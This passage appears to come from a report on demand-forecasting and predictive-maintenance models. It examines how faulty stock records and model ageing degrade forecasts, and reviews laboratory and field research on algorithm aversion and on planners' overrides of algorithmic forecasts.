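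These percentages are less reliable than the size of the study suggests. The researchers matched the shops on earlier sales, among other things, but then compared only sales after the count, so any remaining difference between the shops became part of the measured effect. The same calculation for the two British shops would give a gain of 4 percent instead of 11, because the shop that counted had lower sales before the count. One fashion retailer in the study had errors in only 6.2 percent of its records, yet its gain was at least 3.8 percent. If those items had average sales, correcting their records would have had to raise their sales by about 60 percent to produce that gain. Differences between the shops probably account for part of it. The report says that establishing causes was not an aim of the study.

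The two studies are also not independent, because an ECR group supported the project behind the British one. Both measured sales rather than forecasts, so neither shows how much a cleaner stock record would improve a demand model. Much of the sales gain could have come from orders the system should already have placed, even if forecasts did not improve.

### Models lose accuracy as they age

A model can also get worse when the records are good. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, define a model's age as the time since it was last trained on current data. They tested four common types of model on 32 datasets: departure delays at 15 US airports, waiting times at 4 hospital facilities, prices of 11 shares, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They chose data with no gaps and no abrupt changes, and used only models that predicted well at first.

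The team simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a later period. They then calculated

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training.

A value of 2 means that the typical error has grown by about 41 percent. Accuracy got worse with age in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. That 91 percent includes slight losses as well as severe ones, so it doesn't measure how large the problem was.

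Some models got worse slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data for several years. In other cases the median error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, so a manager who watched only the median would have missed the problem.

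Errors could also vary with the seasons, even in predictions of delays less than an hour ahead. A neural network trained on three months of weather had larger seasonal swings in error and higher peaks than one trained on a full year. A depot that refits its model only on the latest quarter's data might see the same pattern, although older data may describe equipment it no longer uses.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift and that its true causes lie in the models. Their evidence shows that some models tolerate change much better than others. But a finished model stays the same, so its average error would not change over time if new cases came from exactly the same process as the training data. That process must therefore have changed in some way that affected the predictions, even if a chart of the target looked steady. For example, a random forest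 predicts share prices by averaging prices from its training data, so it cannot predict a price above the highest in that data and will fail if the price keeps climbing. A linear model may follow the rise without trouble.

Falling accuracy may also mean that the target has become harder to predict. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle warn that common measures do not distinguish this from a model's failure to adapt, and they propose three new measures. A planner can start by comparing her model's error with that of a simple forecast that repeats last week's demand. Suppose the model's typical error rises from 10 units to 15. If the simple forecast's error rises from 14 to 21, demand has become more erratic and the model is as useful as before. If the simple forecast's error stays at 14, the model is now less accurate than the simple forecast, and the planner should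 refit or replace it.

A firm can run the ageing test on its own past data before it chooses a model. For instance, it can train each candidate on one year of data and score it on each month of the next. The candidate that scores best in the first month may not be the best by the sixth.

### Drift at Instacart and outdated files at Mercury

Instacart, a US grocery delivery firm, uses a model to predict which items its shoppers will find in each store. In early 2020, as the pandemic changed what people bought and shelves emptied, the model's accuracy dropped. This was drift, because even if the old records were all correct, they were no longer a good guide to what would be on the shelf.

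On a chart of accuracy, a data fault can look the same as a change in conditions. If a chain's stock feed had failed that month and sent old quantities, predictions for that chain's stores would also have got worse. Repairing the feed would have fixed that, but Instacart needed a model that gave more weight to recent weeks. Instacart could notice the change quickly because a shopper learns at the shelf whether an item is there. A workshop that predicts bearing failures six months ahead may need six months to notice the same kind of change.

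Mercury, which ships temperature-controlled medical devices and biological samples, uses a chatbot to answer its logistics coordinators' questions. Its chief executive, Josh Medow, told TechTarget that the first version failed because it drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones. The chatbot became reliable only after he disconnected it from the company's wider data and gave it a set of verified, current documents.

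TechTarget calls these documents a "training set", but the account suggests that the chatbot searched them for answers when someone asked a question. If so, the fault was in the documents and not in the chatbot's training data. A firm can fix such a fault by removing the old file, without retraining the model.

The Mercury case rests on one executive's account, with no figures for how often either version was wrong. Firms seldom publish failures like this, and those that do usually also report a fix. When 18 organisations met for the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *Roundtable on Data Management* (2019), the organisers encouraged candour by not attributing statements to named firms. In a survey before the meeting, 64 percent of participants named data quality as a challenge, but that figure does not show how many had a model fail because of it.

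Even with full access, an auditor can rarely show that a data fault caused a model's errors, because demand may have changed or someone may have refitted the model in the months when the records were wrong. The clearest test is to correct the records, refit the same model and compare both versions on later outcomes, but this works only if the firm kept the old records and the old model.

### How failing models show, and how to find the cause

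Forecasts that are persistently too low at one site or for a few items, but good elsewhere, suggest faulty local records. The problem may not show in company-wide figures, for example if one workshop swaps its failure codes, so planners need to check errors by site and by item. They should also check by product type, since DeHoratius and Raman found that product categories accounted for 26.4 percent of the variation in record errors and stores for only 2.7 percent.

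A physical count can confirm the suspicion only if she also orders one at a depot where the forecasts are good. When 60 percent of records are wrong almost everywhere, finding wrong records at the problem site proves little. The records there should be worse than at the other depot, with errors in a direction that explains the forecasts. If they are not, demand may have changed locally, perhaps because a new fleet moved in. With thousands of items, some will look biased for a few months by chance, so it is worth waiting to see whether the bias continues before ordering a count.

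A sudden jump in errors on the day a supplier, sensor or software version changed suggests a problem with the data feed. The first check is to compare the rate of missing values in each column before and after that day, counting placeholders as missing. If 2 percent of truck load entries were blank last week and 20 percent are blank this week, the analyst has probably found the fault.

A data feed can have a normal rate of missing or odd values and still be wrong, because every row can hold a plausible but incorrect value. Suppose a carrier's new software records loads in US short tons, which are about 10 percent lighter than metric tonnes. A 10-tonne load appears as 11, and a model that adds 5 minutes per tonne predicts 5 minutes too many. The analyst would find the error by comparing the column's average before and after the change, or by weighing a few trucks. If the feed is sound, conditions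 may have changed that week, as they did for Instacart, or an ageing model may have suddenly become inaccurate.

Plans can swing from one run to the next for several reasons. If a supplier ships only in boxes of 24, successive forecasts of 71, 73, 70 and 74 units for the same week make the order alternate between three boxes and four. The ordering rule causes this swing, and better data would hardly help. Late entries can also make plans swing. If the storekeeper enters all withdrawals on Friday, Thursday's plan uses a stock figure that is too high, and Monday's plan reverses Thursday's.

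The analyst can separate these causes by saving the inputs from one run and running the model on them again. If the forecast changes, the instability comes from the software or from random steps in the fitting procedure. If it doesn't, she can compare the saved inputs from two runs to see which entries changed. She can also compare the model with a simple baseline, such as the average of the last eight weeks. If the baseline is steadier and just as accurate, the model's swings aren't responses to real demand, and the planner can use the baseline without losing accuracy while the analyst looks for the fault.

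Faulty data is hardest to recognise when a model scores well in tests but the shelves are empty or the machines keep breaking down. This suggests that the test data share a fault with the training data, so the check has to use later outcomes recorded separately from the log. For example, a depot can list the requests it turns away. A workshop that replaces bearings when a model predicts they will fail can inspect the ones it removes. If nearly all are sound, the model is raising too many false alarms, even if it scored well against the repair log.

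## Laboratory studies of people who see a model make mistakes

A mechanic who removes ten bearings because a model flagged them, and finds nine in good condition, will trust the model less. It is easier to judge in a laboratory whether people lose too much trust. Experimenters can let some people see a model make mistakes, then check whether they stop using it even though it forecasts better than they do.

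Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers and predict how well real business students had done relative to their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Of four equal groups of participants, one saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results, one made their own forecasts and saw the results, one saw both sets of forecasts, and one saw no forecasts or results. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

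In two online experiments, people estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. In another experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts about business students and a stranger's.

The table compares people who had seen both the model and a human forecaster perform with people who had not seen the model perform. The fall in the last column is calculated from the published chi-squared statistics, which measure how far two groups' choices differ. The calculation assumes that between 30 and 70 percent of people chose the model overall.

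| Task and choice | Model's average error | People's average error | Fall in share choosing the model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, model or self | 22.1 | 26.6 | 37–41 |
| Airline passengers, model or self (410 people) | 4.5 | 8.9 | 12–13 |
| Airline passengers, model or self (1,036 people) | 4.3 | 8.3 | 14–16 |
| Business students, model or stranger | 22.0 | 26.6 | 22–24 |

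Of the people who saw both perform, 83 percent saw the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues left out the other 17 percent, the fall remained statistically significant in every experiment except the smaller airline one.

Seeing human mistakes had much less effect than seeing the model's mistakes. Among participants who made forecasts about business students, average confidence in the model was 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale if they had not seen it perform, and 2.5 to 2.6 if they had. Their confidence in their own forecasts was between 2.5 and 2.7 in all four groups, although their errors were larger than the model's.

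Some of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. People who had seen no forecasts expected 47 percent of the model's to fall within 5 percentiles of the truth, but the average bonuses imply that only 18 percent did. After watching the model, people expected 28 to 37 percent, which was closer but still too high. However, those who had seen both sets of forecasts were still far too optimistic about their own. They expected 32 percent to be that close, when the true figure was about 14 percent.

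The same people still expected the model to do slightly better than they would. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. A questionnaire about confidence would therefore have overestimated how many people would use the model.

### Why people might prefer a worse forecaster

In the 2015 data, participants in every group thought the model more likely than a person to get an answer exactly right. This does not support the proposed explanation that people hope for a perfect forecast and think only a human can make one. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggests a related explanation, that people accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. Suppose a model is always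 off by 10 units, while a planner is exactly right half the time and off by 30 the other half. The model's average error is smaller (10 versus 15), but a planner whose manager praises only exact forecasts would do better to use her own forecasts.

In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were less likely to choose the model when they earned a bonus for coming within 20 percentiles of the correct answer than when the bonus depended on their average error. The easier target made them more confident in themselves, but not in the model. A planner whose firm accepts any forecast within a wide margin may likewise see little need for a model's help.

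Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, argue that the usual experiment exaggerates aversion to algorithms because people feel that a forecast they have worked on is theirs, and they know the reasons behind it but not those behind the model's. The researchers therefore gave business practitioners two finished forecasts, one from a person and the other from either a second person or an algorithm, and asked them to use both in a forecast for their superior. The researchers found very little aversion.

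People's reluctance to abandon their own work probably explains part of the earlier result. In the business-student task, the fall was smaller when people chose between the model and a stranger than when they chose between the model and themselves. But it did not disappear, so this reluctance does not explain all of the aversion.

Kotzian and colleagues also found that practitioners noticed when a human source had the better record, but noticed an algorithm's better record only when its lead was wider. Trust had no effect on whether they used a forecast. If this holds in a depot, a campaign to make planners trust a model may not change what they order.

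### Evidence that people prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimates about a picture and forecasts of songs' popularity. In *Algorithm aversion*, Collins quotes their summary alongside his own essay on resistance to algorithms and asks how the two findings fit together.

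Studies of "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" agree more than those names suggest. Like people in the appreciation studies, most people in the 2015 aversion experiments preferred the model when they knew nothing about its performance. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is usually the choice a planner faces. People who made forecasts for a living followed algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Experiments on students may therefore understate resistance among experienced planners.

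People sometimes still prefer a model's advice after seeing it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues cite research by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought an "expert system" had produced it, even after they had seen the system err.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted the maths scores of real school pupils and learned beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The figures that follow come from an earlier draft of the paper.

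People were much more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them made little difference. Among people who had to accept or reject all 20 forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could replace ten of the forecasts entirely. A second experiment, run online, also tested smaller limits. In it, 47 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71, 71 and 68 percent when they could move them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively.

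Letting planners adjust the model helps even if their changes make it slightly worse, because more of them use it. Suppose ten planners have typical errors of 30 units on their own, and the model's typical error is 20. If three of them use a fixed model and the rest work alone, the average error is 27. If seven use an adjustable model and their changes raise its error to 22, the average is 24.4.

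When people can change a model's forecasts, the gain in accuracy depends on how much they change them. In the airline task, 77 percent chose the model when they could replace ten of its forecasts, compared with 47 percent when they could change none, but the first group's forecasts were no more accurate than the second's. Some in the first group who used the model made large changes, and those who rejected it forecast especially badly.

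*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Again, more people used the model when they could adjust it. Sixty-eight participants forecast better than the model, and all but one of them had seen its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that seeing the forecasts helped people find and correct the model's mistakes. But each person made only 20 forecasts, and small random changes to a model's forecasts would improve them in almost half of such short runs.

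Dietvorst and colleagues report that people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts when they could change them, so the wish for control isn't specific to algorithms.

A narrow limit on how much planners may change a forecast is a good compromise when the model is better than the planner everywhere, but a poor one when some of the records are bad. If a frozen stock record has made the forecast for seals almost 40 percent too low, a planner who may change it by only 10 percent has to order too few, even if she knows the cause.

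### Easy mistakes and early mistakes

Some of a model's mistakes are obvious to a planner before the outcome is known. If the depot issues two seals every week and the model predicts none for the next month, she can reject that forecast at once. She might also conclude that a model that gets such a simple forecast wrong can't be good at harder ones.

*Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006) found that people lose trust in an automated aid when it fails at tasks they can easily do themselves. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 US adults ten of the tool's attempts, of which one, three or five failed, and placed the failures among either the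 simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew a new diagram correctly.

More failures led to lower bids, but where the failures occurred made little difference.

| Failures seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 |
| On simple diagrams | $0.23 |
| On complex diagrams | $0.25 |

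The gap between simple and complex diagrams was small enough to be due to chance. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more, so such failures may affect beliefs without affecting use. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people rated a model as less accurate after it failed on easy cases, but those experiments measured opinions, not use.

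The bids do not suggest that people overreacted to failures. If someone expects the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration, the best bids are $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a fall of 20 cents between one failure and five. The actual bids fell by only 6 cents. They were low from the start, perhaps because participants had to write their own instructions and some of the new diagrams were harder.

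In a depot, an obvious mistake in one forecast is often evidence about the reliability of others. A forecast of zero for a part in steady use suggests that its stock record is no longer being updated, and the same storekeeper may have made similar errors on other parts. The planner would then have good reason to trust all forecasts for that storeroom less, but not those for other sites.

The timing of mistakes may matter too. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) lists the order in which errors occur among the influences on over-reliance. The order can also lead to under-reliance. If planners give up on a model when at least two of its first three forecasts are bad, about 10 percent of them will give up on a model that is right 80 percent of the time. If they instead wait for ten forecasts and give up only when more than half are bad, fewer than 1 percent will. People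 who give up early may never see the later forecasts that would have changed their minds. A firm that introduces a model before correcting its stock records therefore risks losing users who would not easily return once the records improved.

### When most alerts are false

A predictive-maintenance model can have high overall accuracy even when most of its alerts are false. In the workshop with 100 failures in 10,000 part-months, suppose a model correctly warns of 95 failures and wrongly raises an alert for 5 percent of the healthy part-months. It would raise 495 false alerts, so about 84 percent of its alerts would be wrong.

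| | Part fails | Part stays healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

The model is right in 9,500 cases out of 10,000, or 95 percent. But only 95 of its 590 alerts are right, which is 16 percent. In the other 9,405 cases where the model is right, it raises no alert, so the mechanic has no reason to open the machine and rarely learns that the model was right. About one mechanic in six would check the machines behind her first ten alerts and find nothing wrong with any of them.

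Whether the mechanic should ignore the alerts depends on costs. It takes about 6.2 inspections, on average, to find one failing part. If finding that part prevents a breakdown, following the alerts saves money whenever a breakdown costs more than 6.2 inspections. An aircraft engine breakdown almost certainly does, but she may be right to let a cheap pump fail if there is a spare beside it.

A modest fault in the data can make a model's alerts much less reliable. If a badly calibrated sensor doubles the false-alarm rate to 10 percent, the model's accuracy falls only from 95 to 90 percent, but the share of alerts that are right falls from 16 to 9 percent. A manager who watches the overall accuracy may think the mechanics are overreacting.

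A mechanic who learns that the system misses failures will start checking machines even when there is no alert, but she has no new reason to ignore alerts. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) compared the effects of misses and false alarms on people who monitored a system while doing another task. False alarms harmed performance more overall, because they made people respond worse both when there was an alarm and when there was none. Misses mainly affected how people behaved when there was no alarm.

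The workshop would get 99 false alarms for every missed failure. Even if one unexpected breakdown damaged the mechanics' trust as much as fifty wasted inspections, the false alarms would do more damage in total. The workshop can reduce false alarms by raising the risk score at which the model issues an alert, but the model will then miss more failures.

### People who keep following a model that has got worse

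People can also rely on a model too much. If drift makes a good model inaccurate, a planner who has learned to approve its proposals without checking them may keep doing so.

An operator may have little chance of noticing from outcomes alone that a model has become less accurate. Suppose she checks 20 forecasts a month, and the share of bad ones rises from 10 to 20 percent, or from an average of two a month to four. She would see four or more bad forecasts in about one month in eight even before the change, and two or fewer in about one month in five after it. She would need several months of records to be confident that anything had changed, and most people do not keep a tally.

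The experiments above also show that people judge a model's performance poorly even with regular feedback. In the larger airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had watched the model make ten forecasts expected it to rank about 15 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only about 6 exactly right. Someone who overestimates a model this much could easily miss a decline in its accuracy.

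Unusual inputs are particularly risky because a model's training data may include few similar cases. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some apartments had odd layouts, and the model made large mistakes in pricing them. People who could see how the model calculated its prices were worse at correcting these mistakes than people who saw only the prices, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layouts. A planner studying how a model weighs stock, season and fleet size could similarly overlook an impossible stock figure.

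This experiment tested a few strange cases but not gradual drift in the data. Drift may be harder to notice because a fleet that slowly switches to electric loaders might not produce any odd-looking rows.

### Telling people how good the model is

*Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* describes two field experiments in which managers made better ordering decisions after being told how accurate an algorithm had been. Both good and bad news about the algorithm helped. Because these were real ordering decisions, the result is more relevant to a depot than most laboratory findings. But the managers may not have become better at spotting bad recommendations. If the algorithm was usually better than they were, following it more often would also have improved their orders.

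Behzad and colleagues separated the two possibilities by counting how often people followed correct and incorrect advice. Their 272 participants judged whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the others received predictions from a model that was right 80 percent of the time. Of those who received predictions, one group saw nothing else, and each of the rest also saw one of three measures: the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals. The team calculated the accuracy for similar individuals by fitting a second, simpler model that learned where the first one tended to go wrong.

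Any information about the model's performance improved people's decisions. Confidence scores and accuracy for similar individuals also helped people tell when to follow the model, and the accuracy figures appeared to work slightly better. Overall accuracy alone can only help a planner decide how much to rely on the model in general, because the same figure, such as 80 percent, applies to every forecast.

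The model was wrong in 8 of the 40 paid cases. By design, only four of these mistakes came with a warning, and in the other four cases the additional information was misleadingly reassuring. A person who rejected only the four mistakes that came with a warning would get 36 cases right, compared with 32 for someone who always followed the model.

Such warnings may fail when the records are flawed. If stockouts have hidden part of the demand for an item, a second model fitted to the same sales records would not detect the bias, and the planner would get no warning. A record of past strengths and weaknesses also goes out of date when conditions change.

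### Showing how the model works

In the bicycle-rental experiment by Bohlen and colleagues, about half of the participants saw charts of how each feature, such as temperature or time of day, changed the forecast. They were slightly more likely than the others to choose the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 180 people faced that choice, so the experiment would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 15 percentage points. Transparency may therefore still have some effect, but the experiment shows that it is not a reliable substitute for letting people adjust forecasts.

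Kotzian and colleagues found that explanations made practitioners slightly more likely to use a forecast, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. Leaving out the explanation therefore did not reduce the use of algorithms' forecasts more than people's.

Transparency can even make decisions worse. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied this in a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. One possible reason is that people correct for something the model has already taken into account. For example, a planner might see that a forecast rests on last month's sales and raise it for a coming promotion. If the model has already counted the promotion, she will order too much.

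Explanations may still be useful for finding bad data. A planner who learns that a forecast of zero is based on a stock record of three seals can check the bin. That would improve the decision and lead to a corrected record, but participants in the experiments above had no way to check or correct the model's inputs.

### Telling people about the quality of the data

The researchers in these experiments also did not tell people how reliable the training data were. Dietvorst and colleagues said only that the model used data from hundreds of past students and that "thoughtful analysts" had built it, which would tend to reassure people.

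The effect of such a disclosure probably depends on how specific it is. Suppose a planner has 100 forecasts. The model is right 90 percent of the time on the 80 with sound records and 30 percent of the time on the 20 with faulty records. The planner on her own would be right 60 percent of the time.

| What she does | Expected number right |
|---|---|
| Rejects every forecast | 60 |
| Follows every forecast | 78 |
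| Rejects 20 forecasts at random after a general warning | 74.4 |
| Rejects the 20 forecasts with faulty records | 84 |

A general warning that a fifth of the records are bad would make the planner rely less on the model without improving her choices, so she would do worse than with no warning. A note beside each affected forecast, such as "stock last counted 14 months ago", could help her score higher than either she or the model would alone. This assumes the firm knows which records to doubt, and the date of the last count is only a rough guide.

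### Mistakes in a laboratory and mistakes from bad records

The stakes in the experiments were small. In the first business-student experiment, people would have earned an average of only $0.40 more by choosing the model, and the task took about 20 minutes. Most participants were students or people recruited online. A planner, by contrast, may see the same model's forecasts for years and have to explain an empty shelf to her manager. Greater responsibility could make her more careful to use the better forecast, or more anxious to avoid blame for trusting a machine.

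The source of the mistakes also matters. The business-student model was wrong mainly because a few facts about a person aren't enough to predict a career, whereas Anthis and colleagues chose how many failures people would see. In the business-student task, a bad forecast for one person was some evidence of the model's general accuracy, but it gave little other reason to expect a bad forecast for the next person.

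Mistakes from bad records tend to repeat. If a frozen stock record makes a model predict 1.2 seals a week when mechanics need two, the model will make a similar mistake every week until someone corrects the data. A planner who stops following that forecast after three bad weeks is acting sensibly, although the same reaction would count as algorithm aversion in the laboratory. She would be wrong to also reject the model's forecasts for parts with sound records. Experimenters could test whether people do this by damaging the records of a few items, letting participants see the resulting errors, and measuring whether they also stop using the forecasts for the other items.

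## Field data on planners who override forecasts

Laboratory participants mostly chose once between a model's forecasts and their own. Planners receive new forecasts every week and can usually change each one, so company records show how their reactions to the forecasts develop over time. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied both settings in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, running two laboratory experiments and analysing about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one.

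In both settings, people lowered forecasts that were too high and raised forecasts that were too low. They reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI. As the system became more accurate, they changed its forecasts less. This is more encouraging than the results of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people made one-off choices, because planners who had to keep working with the forecasts noticed the improvement.

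McKinley and colleagues argue that managers react more strongly to AI because they expect more of it. Managers know that an AI system uses more data and more complex methods, so the same error disappoints them more.

The laboratory and field results differed on the effect of AI on its own. In the laboratory, McKinley and colleagues found no significant difference between adjustments to AI forecasts and to traditional ones, apart from the stronger response to poor performance. At the retailer, planners made significantly larger adjustments to the AI forecasts. But those planners got an unfamiliar system as well as a new label. Anyone who had spent years learning where the old model went wrong had to start again, and might have adjusted any new system's forecasts more.

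Whether the stronger reaction is a mistake depends on why the forecast was wrong. Errors from bad records tend to repeat, so a larger correction will often bring the next forecast closer to demand. If the forecast was too high only because of an unusually quiet month, the next one needs no cut, and a larger cut does more harm. Data on performance alone can't distinguish these cases.

### Forecast accuracy with and without overrides

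The usual benchmark for judging overrides is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of them, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help, but small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones.

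*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the companies as a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. At the three manufacturers, overrides lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. If the planners had made only their downward changes, the error would have fallen by over 20 points.

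Fildes and Goodwin attribute the bad upward changes to optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. They think large changes did better because making one takes some courage, so planners usually have a good reason for it.

These results do not cover the slowest-moving stock. An earlier version of the benchmark study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), left out cases with sales or forecasts below 10 units, which would exclude much of a spare-parts depot's stock.

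In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) analysed 30 million forecasts from a more modern AI system at a large European retailer. Each forecast covered one product in one shop on one day of 2019. Planners commonly made large increases to the forecasts, but these were often inaccurate. Large decreases were rarer but generally more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

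*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where the study began, adds that planners changed about 5 percent of the forecasts and improved half of those they changed. Planners tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the system had already accounted for. When they had information unavailable to the system, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that a change would improve the forecast rose above 70 percent.

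*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

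### A spare-parts retailer where overrides raised profit

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found a more favourable result. They ran a field experiment at a chain that sells spare parts, where an algorithm uses a demand forecast to make inventory decisions. The company's merchants could override the forecast before the algorithm used it for some products, but not for others. Overrides raised profit by 4.92 percent on average.

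The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Kesavan and colleagues report the mean squared forecast errors, adjusted for the number of shops under review, in a web appendix.

| Products | Error without overrides | Error with overrides |
|---|---|---|
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| Growing | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |

Only the improvements for high-margin and growing products were statistically significant. Margin here means a product's total gross margin in the previous year, so a cheap part that sells in large numbers can count as high-margin.

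The appendix also tests whether the merchants did more than correct a constant bias. Write ε for the model's error, forecast minus demand, and η for the merchant's change. The variance of the error after the change is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

Every set of changes adds its own variance, var(η). The errors become less scattered only if the changes offset the model's errors strongly enough, which requires a covariance between the changes and the errors below −½ var(η). Suppose a model's forecast is 10 units too high for one part and 10 too low for another. A merchant who lowers the first forecast by 8 and raises the second by 8 reduces both errors to 2. If she instead makes changes of 8 in random directions, the typical error rises from 10 to about 12.8.

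At the spare-parts chain, the planners' changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the model's errors, so they reduced the variance of the errors by 1,768. The average change was only 0.32, so the changes did little to correct a constant bias. They were about the right size, since making each one an eighth smaller would have reduced the variance by 1,806, only slightly more.

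Kesavan and colleagues interpret this as merchants adding private information to the forecast. The covariance shows that the merchants anticipated the model's errors, but not how. They may have known about a supplier's plans, or recognised a pattern that a better model would also have learned.

### Why overrides helped in one company and not in another

The grocery and spare-parts results may differ partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. Suppose a depot sells one kind of valve with a margin of £200 and ten kinds of gasket with a margin of £1 each. Overrides reduce the error for the valve from 3 units to 1 and raise the error for each gasket from 3 to 4. The average error rises from 3 units to 3.7. But if each unit of error costs the margin on one unit, the total cost falls from £630 to £240.

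The gains at the spare-parts chain had a similar pattern. The fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about 97 percent of the net gain in profit, and overrides lowered profit for several groups of low-margin products. Merchants changed the forecasts for about 80 percent of established products, whether the margin was high or low. They could have left many of the low-margin forecasts alone without losing money.

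A score can also mislead when the planner was aiming at something other than expected demand. At the national retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied, upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32 to 65 percent. The forecasters called their numbers forecasts, but they were setting stock levels high enough to avoid running out. A planner who raises a forecast from 500 to 550 as a safety reserve will usually miss the demand figure, but she may still have made a good decision. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov found that the same confusion between forecasts and stock levels leads forecasters to overestimate sales.

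Whether an override helps depends partly on the product, because a model learns little from a short sales history. An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that overrides reduced profit by 5.77 percent overall, though they raised it for growth-stage products and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Most groceries in an ordinary year probably resemble the mature parts, with long sales histories that leave planners less to add.

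The two experiments on parts still had opposite results overall. One possible reason is that merchants intervened at different stages. In the earlier experiment they overrode the decision tool, whereas in the later one they changed a forecast and left the rest of the calculation to the algorithm. A merchant may know that demand for a part will rise without being good at working out how many to stock.

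Whether an override helps probably depends more on what the planner knows than on how uncertain demand is, because studies disagree about the effect of uncertainty. In *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) studied about 1,888 retail products and found that people added most to long-range AI forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least to short-range ones when uncertainty was high. By contrast, FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, by Choi, Forker and colleagues, describes a car-parts retailer where managers' judgement was more valuable for new parts and parts with volatile demand.

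Both findings can be right if the uncertainty has different sources. Nobody can foresee random daily swings in yoghurt sales, so a planner who reacts to them only adds noise. But if demand for a brake part is volatile because workshops are switching to a new car model, a manager who talks to the workshops may learn of the change before it appears in the sales records.

Even so, only about one in five overrides at that retailer seems to have been justified. Managers overrode the model's stocking recommendation in 48 percent of decisions, and in 38 percent of all decisions they overrode one they probably should have followed.

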